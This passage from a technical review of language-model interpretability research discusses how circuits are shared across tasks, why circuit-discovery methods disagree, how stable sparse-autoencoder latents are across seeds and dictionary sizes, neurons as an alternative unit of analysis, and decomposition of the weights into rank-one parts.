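The latent circuits behaved much like neuron circuits. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model and over 90% for components on every task. The specificity gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy for latents and 29.7% for neurons. Latent circuits were much smaller, however, averaging 226 latents compared with 2,242 neurons. Making the dictionaries four times larger did not improve reuse on the three tasks tested.

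These experiments may underestimate the latents' effects. The SAEs left up to 53% of the variance unexplained, and the team held the error terms fixed during each ablation, so any information in those terms remained intact.

The name task shows why consistency can be misleading. Removing the 256 latents that recurred in half of the examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top latents instead made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring latents represent the wording of the prompt, while the latents that select the name differ between examples. We would expect this if a common procedure operates on the names as data, since a latent for "Matthew" has no role in a sentence about other people.

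Low reuse is therefore weak evidence against subroutines. The addition-table latent for "6 and 9" in Claude 3.5 Haiku is one of the best candidates for a subroutine, but only 2% of random sums have one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, so the latent could never appear in half of the examples. Any mechanism that works like a table with many entries will score badly on this measure.

Li and Subramani used neurons as their main fine-grained unit partly because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* questions the advantage that Marks and colleagues found for latents. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of an MLP block's output vector, which mix the contributions of its neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller. Switching to RelP closed most of the remaining difference between neurons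 and latents, and about 200 neurons then reproduced nearly all of the model's performance. Small circuits alone are therefore not a reason to prefer latents, although the tenfold difference in Gemma 2 2B suggests that latents can still be more compact.

### What the shared components might be doing

For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani also split the component circuits into components that both tasks use and components that only one uses, keeping only those that appear in every example. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components exclusive to one task usually harmed the other tasks about as much as that task, or more. But removing those exclusive to addition reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. This is consistent with the evidence for a compact adder in Llama-3.1-8B, though the team did not work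 out what the exclusive components compute.

The shared core might mean that the circuits are too coarse, but Li and Subramani also suggest that models may develop general-purpose operations that support many behaviours. If so, it was a mistake to expect separate circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads belong to all six task circuits. One of these heads mostly attends to the start of the text, which often means it contributes little. Another gives between a third and a half of its attention to the digits in sums, the truth values in logical expressions and the names in the name task. It could be a general routine for fetching relevant words, but its attention pattern does not show what it does with them.

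To distinguish these readings, researchers need to look inside the shared components and move their outputs between tasks. If an MLP block contains unrelated mechanisms, two tasks should depend on different neurons or directions in it, and an output from one task should be useless in the other. If the block performs a common operation, the same directions should matter in both tasks, and an output moved from one should still work in the other. The errors after an ablation would also help. Without a fetching head, a model should still answer a sum with a number and the name task with a name, but often the wrong one.

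The neuron circuits give some support to the first reading. Under EAP-IG, the component circuits of pairs of tasks have an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while their neuron circuits barely overlap. But differences in circuit size exaggerate that contrast, and comparing single neurons would miss a shared direction that is spread over many of them.

### Why discovery methods disagree

EAP-IG and RelP often find different circuits for the same task. Their component circuits have an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between two tasks under EAP-IG alone. The choice of method therefore matters more than the choice of task, although EAP-IG's strong preference for MLP blocks inflates the 0.56. Still, a list of components from a single method does not reliably show how a model performs a task. The contrast between components and neurons is better supported because it appears under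 both methods.

Part of the disagreement comes from approximation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) point out in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that EAP-IG gives equal weight to every gradient along the path between the two prompts, even where the unit's activation hardly changes. Suppose the activation stays at 0 and the gradient is 0 in the first half of the path, then the activation rises to 4 and the gradient is 1 in the second half. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 4 by the average gradient of 0.5 and gets 2. Weighting each gradient by the change in activation at that point gives $0 \times 0 + 1 \times 4 = 4$. With this correction, circuits from different samples of the same data agreed at least as well as before, and often better.

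Better approximations cannot remove all of the variation. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on the name task and found that these effects varied widely from one prompt to the next. An average over prompts can therefore depend heavily on which prompts the researcher chose.

A model may also contain more than one set of connections that can perform the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained masks to find circuits in GPT-2 that perform a task when every other connection is set to zero. They added a penalty for reusing connections from an earlier circuit. For the name task, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both chose the right name every time. The circuits shared only 96 connections, while random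 sets of those sizes would share about 46. Even without the penalty, when they ran 20 searches for each of nine tasks, about 1% of the connections or fewer appeared in all 20 circuits for a task. Two methods can therefore return different circuits that both pass the usual tests.

The two circuits are not necessarily independent mechanisms. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from the model, its accuracy fell to 46%, even though about 93% of the second circuit's connections were still in place. Either the few shared connections are essential to both circuits, or the rest of the model interferes with the second one. Training a mask can also produce a working circuit that the model does not normally use, as Lepori and colleagues found with random networks.

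### Several mechanisms within one task

Averaging over examples assumes that the model handles them all in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, first show that the usual tests would not reveal that this assumption is false. They mixed sums with an "entity binding" task and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the entity binding task, the model reads a list of objects in labelled boxes and must say what one box contains. The table gives the faithfulness of each circuit, where a score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model.

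| Circuit found on | Tested on sums | Tested on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit looks as good as the specialised ones, but 98% of its connections come from at least one of them. A researcher who treated the mixture as one task could easily mistake two mechanisms for one.

The team then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the number of items or the kind of names, and tested whether a circuit from one variant worked on another. Of 136 comparisons across three models, 43 succeeded in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither.

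A one-way success may mean that one mechanism contains another, much as Mondorf and colleagues' circuit for repeating a string could also copy it. The seven failures in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms, but they are rare. The tasks also differ greatly, and 101 of the 136 comparisons come from the box task. Circuits for completing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions every time. In the box task, Rai and colleagues found that the position of the answer matters. A circuit that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct uses for the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that box and 0.27 on the last.

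Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples before looking for circuits. Their method scores every connection on each example, groups examples with similar scores without using the variant labels, and finds a circuit for each group. In all seven double failures, it put the two variants mostly into different groups, and in four, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants. In the other comparisons, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

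Wu and colleagues found an even sharper division in GPT-2 small, where circuits for subject-verb agreement fell into two families according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each family but almost not at all between them. They also found no strong evidence that training sparse models solves the problem. They conclude that nobody can find a complete circuit for a task that can be phrased in endless ways. That goes too far, since a small number of mechanisms might still cover most phrasings.

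Counting shared units can also miss differences in the signals between them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports that models reuse components for the name task in different languages, but that the signals between those components are often specific to one language.

### Heads that name the task

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* uses a more selective search and finds greater consistency across wordings. It compares prompts that give an instruction, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with prompts that give examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". The study translates each attention head's output into the vocabulary words it most strongly promotes. Some heads, which the study calls lexical task heads, promote words that describe the task instead of the answer. For questions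 about capitals, one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "cities", and for antonyms another promotes "opposite".

The 73% overlap between prompting styles mentioned earlier is an average for these heads over 17 tasks. A head qualifies only if its output describes the task, so the definition partly ensures that a shared head produces similar words in both styles. The threshold is also low, requiring only one suitable word among the top ten in at least 10% of prompts.

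Patching provides more independent evidence. The team averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts, which removes most information about particular answers, and inserted the averages into a prompt that contained only "Japan:". Averages from prompts with instructions and from prompts with examples improved accuracy by similar amounts. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though that task used some of the same heads. The head that promotes "cities" for capitals promotes "companies" for questions about who makes a product. This resembles a routine that takes the task as an argument, although the study does not show that the head performs the same internal operation each time.

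Other heads retrieve the answer. Strengthening the lexical task heads' output led more of these retrieval heads to promote the right answer, and some prompts that had failed began to work. Examples in a prompt can also suggest a competing task. If the examples for "who makes this product?" include "Hwasong-6: North Korea", the model may infer that it should name a country. Such prompts activated the heads for the intended task less strongly and those for the competing task more strongly.

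The lexical task heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so other parts of the model must also represent the task. Function vectors are one candidate, so the model may represent a task in two forms, one that survives a change of prompting style and one that mostly does not.

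## Whether learned latents are stable units

A circuit made of latents is only as well defined as its latents. If latents are the network's own units, two dictionaries trained on the same layer should contain the same latents. Several teams have tested this by retraining dictionaries with a different random seed or size, and others have asked whether the network's neurons would work just as well as latents.

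### Splitting and absorption

When a dictionary grows, a broad latent often becomes several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from earlier work in which a small dictionary had one latent for base64 text, while a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters in such text. The two dictionaries imply different numbers of base64 detectors in the model, though neither dictionary is wrong.

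In absorption, a general latent does not fire on inputs that a more specific latent covers instead. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a latent for tokens that start with L, which may fail to fire on "lion" if the dictionary also has a latent for that token.

The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose that the direction for "starts with L" and the direction for the animal are perpendicular, and that both have strength 1 on "lion". With two separate latents, the penalty is $2\lambda$. A single "lion" latent that writes both directions gives the same reconstruction with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. The general "starts with L" latent then doesn't activate on "lion", even though its label implies that it should. A researcher who removed that latent to hide first letters from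 the model would leave the first letter of "lion" in place.

### Dictionaries from different seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on one MLP block of Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million weights. The SAEs had 32,768 latents each and saw the same data in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. Latents come in no particular order, so the team used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one dictionary with one in the other and makes the pairs as similar as possible on average. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

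Only 42% of the latents were shared, and the figure was 30% for dictionaries of about 131,000 latents in Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia block, about 35% of a typical dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it. If a big enough dictionary eventually found the true list of features, we would expect larger dictionaries to overlap more. The unshared latents were not all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well.

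Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappears. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other dictionaries. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, and they also used a different model and a smaller dictionary. They call a latent stable if it reappears at least 95% of the time and unstable if it reappears at most 5% of the time. The shares depend heavily on the type of SAE:

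| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The older ReLU design is by far the most stable, but it reconstructs the activations least accurately. About 8% of TopK latents were still unstable even after training on ten billion tokens.

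Removing stable latents affected the model's next-token predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make up for how rarely the unstable ones fire. The unstable latents also tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic labels, compared with 11% for stable latents.

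Some latents may be unstable because SAEs use single directions to describe a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had unrelated directions, and the other twenty lay in one plane. SAEs found the eighty almost perfectly every time, but latents in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The SAEs had found the plane but divided it differently with each seed. This fits the planes that Shai and colleagues found in small transformers. In GPT-2, however, the unstable latents effectively span about 60% of the layer's dimensions. Any two subspaces that large overlap a great deal, so finding similar subspaces across seeds is much weaker evidence than it would be for a plane.

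Agreement between seeds also doesn't prove that a latent is real. The dictionaries are all trained on the same objective, and if that objective favours one latent for "blue square" over separate latents for "blue" and "square", they may all make the same mistake.

### Networks with random weights

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, and most latents were unstable, but automatic labels could still score highly. Even a random network passes on information about its input, and a latent that fires on certain words is easy to label. A readable label is therefore poor evidence that training the network produced a feature. Stability across seeds is better evidence because it differs clearly between the trained and random networks. It shows that the trained network's activations have structure that SAEs can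 find repeatedly, but not that later layers use that structure.

### Smaller and larger dictionaries

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find a *canonical* set of units, which would be unique and complete, with units that cannot be divided further. They compared eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, and two for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

One experiment tested completeness by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, which is now added twice, so the new latent can only replace an old one. The experiment found latents of both kinds. The dictionary with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close match in the dictionary half its size, including one for the phrase "make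 sure". A small dictionary therefore leaves some information out altogether, in addition to being coarser than a large one.

To test whether latents can be divided, the team trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It used 2,304 "meta-latents" to reconstruct the directions of 49,152 latents, with about four active for each. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the labels of a latent's active meta-latents, a language model picked the latent's label from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so large SAEs seem to contain combinations of what small ones represent separately.

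Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives canonical units. The evidence against completeness is stronger than the evidence against indivisibility. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The overlap between Einstein's direction and those for scientists and Germany doesn't show that the model assembles Einstein from them, because related meanings would overlap anyway. The overlap with the direction for a capital E is stronger evidence, because absorption would leave that component in a latent for a specific name.

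### When two latents count as the same

These comparisons mostly treat two latents as the same if they write similar directions. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, point out that we could instead compare the texts on which they fire or their effects on the model's output. They measure how far two latents with activations $h_j$ and $h_k$ fire together by

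$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\overline{h_j h_k}}{\sqrt{\overline{h_j^2}\;\overline{h_k^2}}},$$

where a bar stands for an average over inputs. Two latents can write identical directions and never fire together, or always fire together and write perpendicular directions. If the rest of the model is roughly linear, the similarity of their effects is $\rho_{jk}$ multiplied by the cosine between their directions after the later layers have transformed them. Latents that never fire on the same token therefore score zero for similarity of effect, even if each does exactly what the other would have done in its place.

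If a latent for base64 splits into three in a larger dictionary, and each accounts for a third of the original's squared activation, then each has $\rho = \sqrt{1/3} \approx 0.58$ with the original. Under a cutoff of 0.7 on this measure, the base64 latent would have no counterpart, although the larger dictionary has lost nothing.

Suvorikova and colleagues measure how much latents overlap rather than deciding whether they are the same feature. They define a latent's energy as its average squared activation and distribute that energy over the latents of the other dictionary, favoring latents that fire together. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, two latents from different seeds both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the method assigned 98.75% of the first latent's energy to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's energy. The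 second latent has about 1.8 times as much energy, and it covers nearly everything the first one does and a good deal more.

The team then compared seeds in three larger models, including GPT-2 small. The weakest latents, which together carried about 10% of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40% of the disagreement. This supports Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that the most important latents are more consistent across dictionaries.

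### Problems among the strongest latents

The strongest latents also tend to be slightly harder to interpret. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined more than 600 SAEs and ranked latents by dominance, the share of the total activation that a latent contributes. For each sampled latent, one language model wrote a label, and another used that label to rank three texts by how strongly the latent would fire. The ranking was exactly right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents, compared with 64.1% for the rest. Zhang and Wang take this as a sign of hidden polysemanticity, where latents that pass the usual checks still respond to unrelated things.

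The 2.3-point gap is small and was not significant for two of the seven types of SAE. Some latents may also score badly because their meaning is hard to put into words. But the direction of the effect is a concern for circuit tracing, which relies most on the latents that contribute most.

Dominant latents were also more redundant, with 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average latent, judged by decoder direction. Zhang and Wang describe one cause as feature sharding, in which several latents write nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "their" and "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in the sample, but only 7 times together. When the team added each latent's direction to the model on 18 prompts where neither was active, both usually raised the probability of the same word, "aim",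 and their overall effects on the output had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

Sharding looks like splitting within a single dictionary. A researcher who ablated the latent for "the" might conclude that the model no longer needed that latent's direction, even though a near-copy of the latent was still writing the direction after "their".

### Adding an adjective

A shovel is still a shovel when it is yellow. If latents combine like items in a list, the latents active on "shovel" should therefore stay active in "yellow shovel", with some for "yellow" added. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns in sentences such as "This is a shovel", adding up to five adjectives one at a time. They always looked at the noun's own tokens and measured the share of its original latents that had gone silent:

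$$\text{lost} = \frac{|F(\text{noun}) \setminus F(\text{adjectives} + \text{noun})|}{|F(\text{noun})|},$$

where $F$ is the set of latents active on the noun. The share was typically between 20% and 60%, and it rose with each adjective. An SAE with a fixed number of active latents could never pass this test, because each new latent pushes out an old one. (The same competition lies behind the switching that Li found after interventions.) But SAEs without a fixed limit lost many latents too. So did Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries at once to reduce absorption, and this suggests that absorption is not the main cause.

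In the small Gemma model that Bolik and colleagues examined most closely, around 60% of the latents lost in middle layers had been active in earlier layers. The model may already have used that information by the time it disappeared. When these latents became inactive on the noun, most of their values had dropped to about zero before the threshold was applied, with no sign that the adjective had suppressed them.

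Some of the losses may be correct. The word before the noun is "a" in "a shovel" but "yellow" in "a yellow shovel", so a latent that tracks the previous word or the grammar of the phrase should change even though the object stays the same. The test clearly shows that a set of active latents is not a list of an object's properties. It gives much less evidence about whether any one latent has a stable function, because Bolik and colleagues did not test how the lost latents affected the model's output.

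### Neurons as an alternative

Researchers turned to dictionaries because many neurons are polysemantic, so the strongest challenge to dictionaries is that neurons may work well enough. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that neuron circuits are about as small as latent circuits. It also repeats the Dallas experiment in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without a dictionary. From 257 influential neurons, the team chose 23 whose automatic descriptions made sense and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other state capitals, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

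In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) argue that many transcoder latents are "neurons in disguise". They compared latents in 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the MLP blocks the transcoders imitate. They counted a latent as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both pointed in nearly the same direction as those of a single neuron. They counted each neuron twice, once for positive and once for negative activations. In late layers, neuron features were a minority of the dictionary but accounted for around half or more of all latent activity.

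Neuron features, the latents that match a neuron, were also the most reproducible. In transcoders with about 32,000 latents for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, roughly 9,800 latents reappeared with a second seed, and 7,600 of them were neuron features. With a million latents, only 22,000 reappeared. That is close to the 20,480 units that the layer's neurons provide, but fewer than half of the 22,000 matched a neuron.

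A further test compared how the outputs of the transcoder and the MLP block change when an input changes slightly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the full transcoder and the neuron features alone both scored about 0.3, while the remaining latents scored about 0.05. The remaining latents help reconstruct the block's output, but they add almost nothing to the transcoder's match with how the block responds to small input changes.

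These results depend on how researchers train the transcoder. In one set-up, many of the other latents hardly moved from their random starting directions, so they may be unstable because they were undertrained. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started some transcoders at the neurons' directions, the share of latents whose encoder resembled a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, with no loss of accuracy. So researchers partly choose how many latents resemble neurons, just as they choose the dictionary size.

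Dictionaries still do some things that neurons cannot. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent responded most strongly to the right phrase in 76% of cases, while single neurons almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several meanings were active, and the transcoder combined small groups of neurons into latents that responded only to red. Neurons are about as easy to interpret as latents when they fire strongly, but harder to interpret when they fire moderately. In early layers, few latents match neurons.

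The challenge weakens the case for dictionaries much more than the case for modular computation. A single neuron that controls whether the model names a capital is, if anything, a better candidate for a part than a latent, because it exists whether or not anyone trains a dictionary. The adder in Llama-3.1-8B also supports the case for modular computation, because neurons and latents both lead to the same mechanism. Shabalin and Piotrowski found latents in three transcoders that match the adder's neurons, and removing what those latents contribute reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. The challenge does weaken the idea that a layer's real parts are mostly patterns spread over many neurons, at least in late layers.

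### Hierarchies and levels of detail

Defenders of dictionaries reply that splitting and absorption come from treating concepts as a flat list. A dictionary could instead keep the general latent and add specific ones beneath it. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build this into the architecture. Each latent may have a parent, and a child can fire only when its parent does:

$$f^*_{\text{child}}(x) = \begin{cases} f_{\text{child}}(x) & \text{if } f^*_{\text{parent}}(x) > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

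A parent latent for "starts with L" could then not be inactive on "lion" while its child was active. Training also requires each upper part of the tree to reconstruct the activation without the levels below it, so that parents have to encode information themselves.

The second requirement is needed because two latents can fire together without being parent and child. Cao and colleagues found a latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", that was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so the usual test counted a latent for those political words as its child. They also require both latents to point towards the child's concept, whose direction they estimate with a separately trained probe. This excludes the political latent. By their measures, Tree SAEs learn more coherent pairs than earlier designs and do as well or better on splitting and absorption.

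A tree makes a dictionary tidier, but the rule that children need active parents belongs to the dictionary, and the model may follow no such rule. It would be more convincing if trees from different seeds agreed, or if removing a parent disrupted everything that depends on its children. The HierarchicalTopK row in the earlier table is modestly encouraging. That method trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active latents, and it was more stable than ordinary TopK at a small cost in accuracy. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries by pooling the latents that reappeared most often across seeds, and these reconstructed activations nearly as well as the originals. (Supporters of splitting the weights instead claim to avoid feature splitting altogether, which the next section examines.)

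Another response is to stop looking for a single correct dictionary. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task, and Paulo and Belrose likewise treat an SAE as a useful way to divide up the activations. A researcher checking whether a model recognises encoded text needs one base64 latent, while one studying how it handles the digits needs three. This approach is sensible, but it means accepting that the latents are descriptions. Descriptions can still predict the effects of an intervention correctly or incorrectly, so some latents are better than others even if researchers are free to choose the level of detail.

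### Which of the five tests instability fails

None of the five tests for a subroutine requires a unique dictionary. Two programmers could divide the same program into different subroutines, and both versions would work. Dictionaries trained with different seeds can therefore disagree even if the network has modular parts. But a result about a single latent needs to be repeated with a second dictionary before anyone treats that latent as part of the network.

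Latents fail most clearly as reusable units. If one latent represents the first letter of most words and another represents it for "lion", tasks that need first letters do not all use the same latent. Splitting and sharding cause the same problem. The network itself may still use one direction for every case, and researchers could test this by removing the whole direction and checking whether performance drops on all the tasks.

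Absorption also breaks separability, because removing the "lion" latent removes information about the first letter as well as the animal. It doesn't break constancy, because constancy concerns only the contexts in which a part is active, and the general latent still does the same thing whenever it fires. Hidden polysemanticity does count against constancy, but the measured effect is small.

The adjective experiment rules out the simplest form of composition, in which the latents for a phrase are those of its words added together. It does not invalidate the result of the swap from Texas to California. These studies have little bearing on specificity because they did not compare the damage to tasks that need a latent with the damage to tasks that don't. Li and Subramani made that comparison for latent circuits in Gemma 2 2B and found a large difference. Repeating it with dictionaries trained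 from other seeds would show whether the difference remains when the latents change.

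## Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Latents may be unstable because SAEs and transcoders divide up a network's activations, which are the results of its computation, rather than the weights, which carry it out. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026), a team led by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire looks for modular units in the weights.

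One reason to split the weights is that a transcoder can reproduce an MLP block's outputs through a different computation, as in Olah's example with absolute values. If researchers split the weights into parts and keep only some of them, they still have a network with the original architecture. The approach also works on attention layers, which transcoders leave out, and it gives researchers parts they can edit directly.

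A network does not seem to use all its weights on every input. For example, weights that read from one direction have no effect when the activation is at right angles to that direction. But the weights are one long list of numbers with no obvious divisions, and parameter decomposition is the search for useful ways to divide them.

### From whole networks to rank-one pieces

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in early 2025. It split a network's weights into several full-size sets that added up to the original weights, and trained them so that each input needed only a few. Each set took as much memory as the whole network, and researchers had to guess how many sets an input would need. The method also used gradients to estimate which sets mattered, and gradient-based estimates are often poor.

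*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the full sets with small pieces of single matrices and tested each piece's importance by removing random amounts of it. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, also searches for the most damaging removals. It has five steps.

1. *Split each weight matrix* into rank-one subcomponents:

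$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta .$$

Each subcomponent measures the activation along one direction, $V_c$, and writes that amount along another, $U_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows superposition. Training keeps the remainder $\Delta$ small.

2. *Estimate what matters.* A second network reads the activations and gives each subcomponent an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token position. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that removing any amount of it should make no difference.

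3. *Remove what does not matter*, by multiplying each subcomponent by

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c ,$$

where $r_c$ is between 0 and 1. If $g_c = 1$, the subcomponent always stays. If $g_c = 0$, the multiplier can take any value from 0 to 1.

4. *Compare the outputs* of the altered and original models, and penalise any difference. Training gives equal weight to random values of $r_c$ and to values that an optimiser has chosen to make the difference as large as possible.

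5. *Penalise importance*, so that each input needs few subcomponents. An extra penalty on those that matter very often encourages training to separate unrelated mechanisms that share one rank-one piece.

A two-by-two matrix shows how the same subcomponent can matter for one input and not for another:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

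| Input | First subcomponent writes | Second subcomponent writes | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 2) | (0, 0) | (4, 2) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |
| (2, 0) | (4, 2) | (2, −2) | (6, 0) |

We can drop the second subcomponent for the input (1, 1) but not for (1, −1), and we need both for (2, 0). The two subcomponents contribute 1 and −1 to the bottom-left entry of the matrix, which cancel to give zero. A search for circuits among single weights would therefore find no connection there, although both subcomponents use that entry.

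### Why any combination of removals matters

A simpler test would remove all the unimportant subcomponents at once and check that the output stays the same, but spurious parts can pass it. Suppose we give the input (2, 0) a special piece of its own,

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which produces the correct output, (6, 0), without help. This looks better than the real explanation because it uses one piece instead of two. The remainder can absorb the difference, so the pieces still add up to the original matrix.

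These explanations fail when we combine them. The input (1, 1) needs only the first subcomponent, and (2, 0) now needs only the special piece, so a network with both pieces should handle both inputs. But it gives (7, 2) instead of (4, 2) for (1, 1), and (10, 2) instead of (6, 0) for (2, 0). With the genuine subcomponents, (1, 1) needs only the first and (2, 0) needs both. Combining those explanations keeps both subcomponents, which together give the right answer for every input.

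Testing every combination rules out the special piece. On the input (1, 1) the piece counts as unimportant, so some tests leave it in place while removing the remainder, and the output changes. More generally, if $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the subcomponents that inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ need, the network made from both sets should satisfy

$$f(x_i \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_i) \quad\text{for } i = 1, 2 .$$

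This follows because the combined set contains everything $x_1$ needs, plus some subcomponents it does not need, and the test covers such cases. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to explain single inputs first, then combine those explanations into accounts of narrow behaviours such as closing brackets, and eventually explain a whole model.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) tested this on a small scale. Its version of the method splits only the weights that matter for chosen inputs and puts the rest of each matrix into one large remainder. The method was applied to the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", first separately and then together. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint result, 69 closely matched subcomponents from the separate runs. Of these, 18 matched the first prompt only, 19 the second only, and 32 both. The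 separate explanations therefore combined fairly well, though two such similar prompts are an easy case.

### The parts of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the full method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of those weights. Training could use up to 38,912 subcomponents but used only about 10,000, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token position.

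The model's prediction loss was 2.71. Removing only the remainders and keeping every subcomponent raised it to 2.72. Random removals raised it to 2.84, and keeping only the important subcomponents raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how the team applied the importance scores. Small increases in loss matter because the last improvements take most of a model's training. The original model had reached 2.84 after about 27% of its pretraining compute and 3.02 after about 8%. By this measure, the removals discard much of what the model learned. An SAE with 16 million latents for one layer of GPT-4 recovered 10% of that model's pretraining compute, but the models are too different for a close comparison.

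Transcoders matched the original model's loss better than the weight decomposition did in some tests, but only under the conditions they were trained for. One kind, trained on the original activations to preserve the model's final output, raised the loss by as little as 0.18. When the team replaced all the MLP blocks in sequence, so that later transcoders received the errors of earlier ones, the loss rose by about 3. The weight decomposition raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every test. This suggests that the decomposition stays closer to the model's own computation, whereas the transcoders had learned to rely on their training conditions.

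The method also seems to avoid feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed roughly constant, whereas transcoders used more latents as their dictionaries grew. When they compared output directions in small and large versions, 57% of the small transcoder's latents had several counterparts in the larger one, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents.

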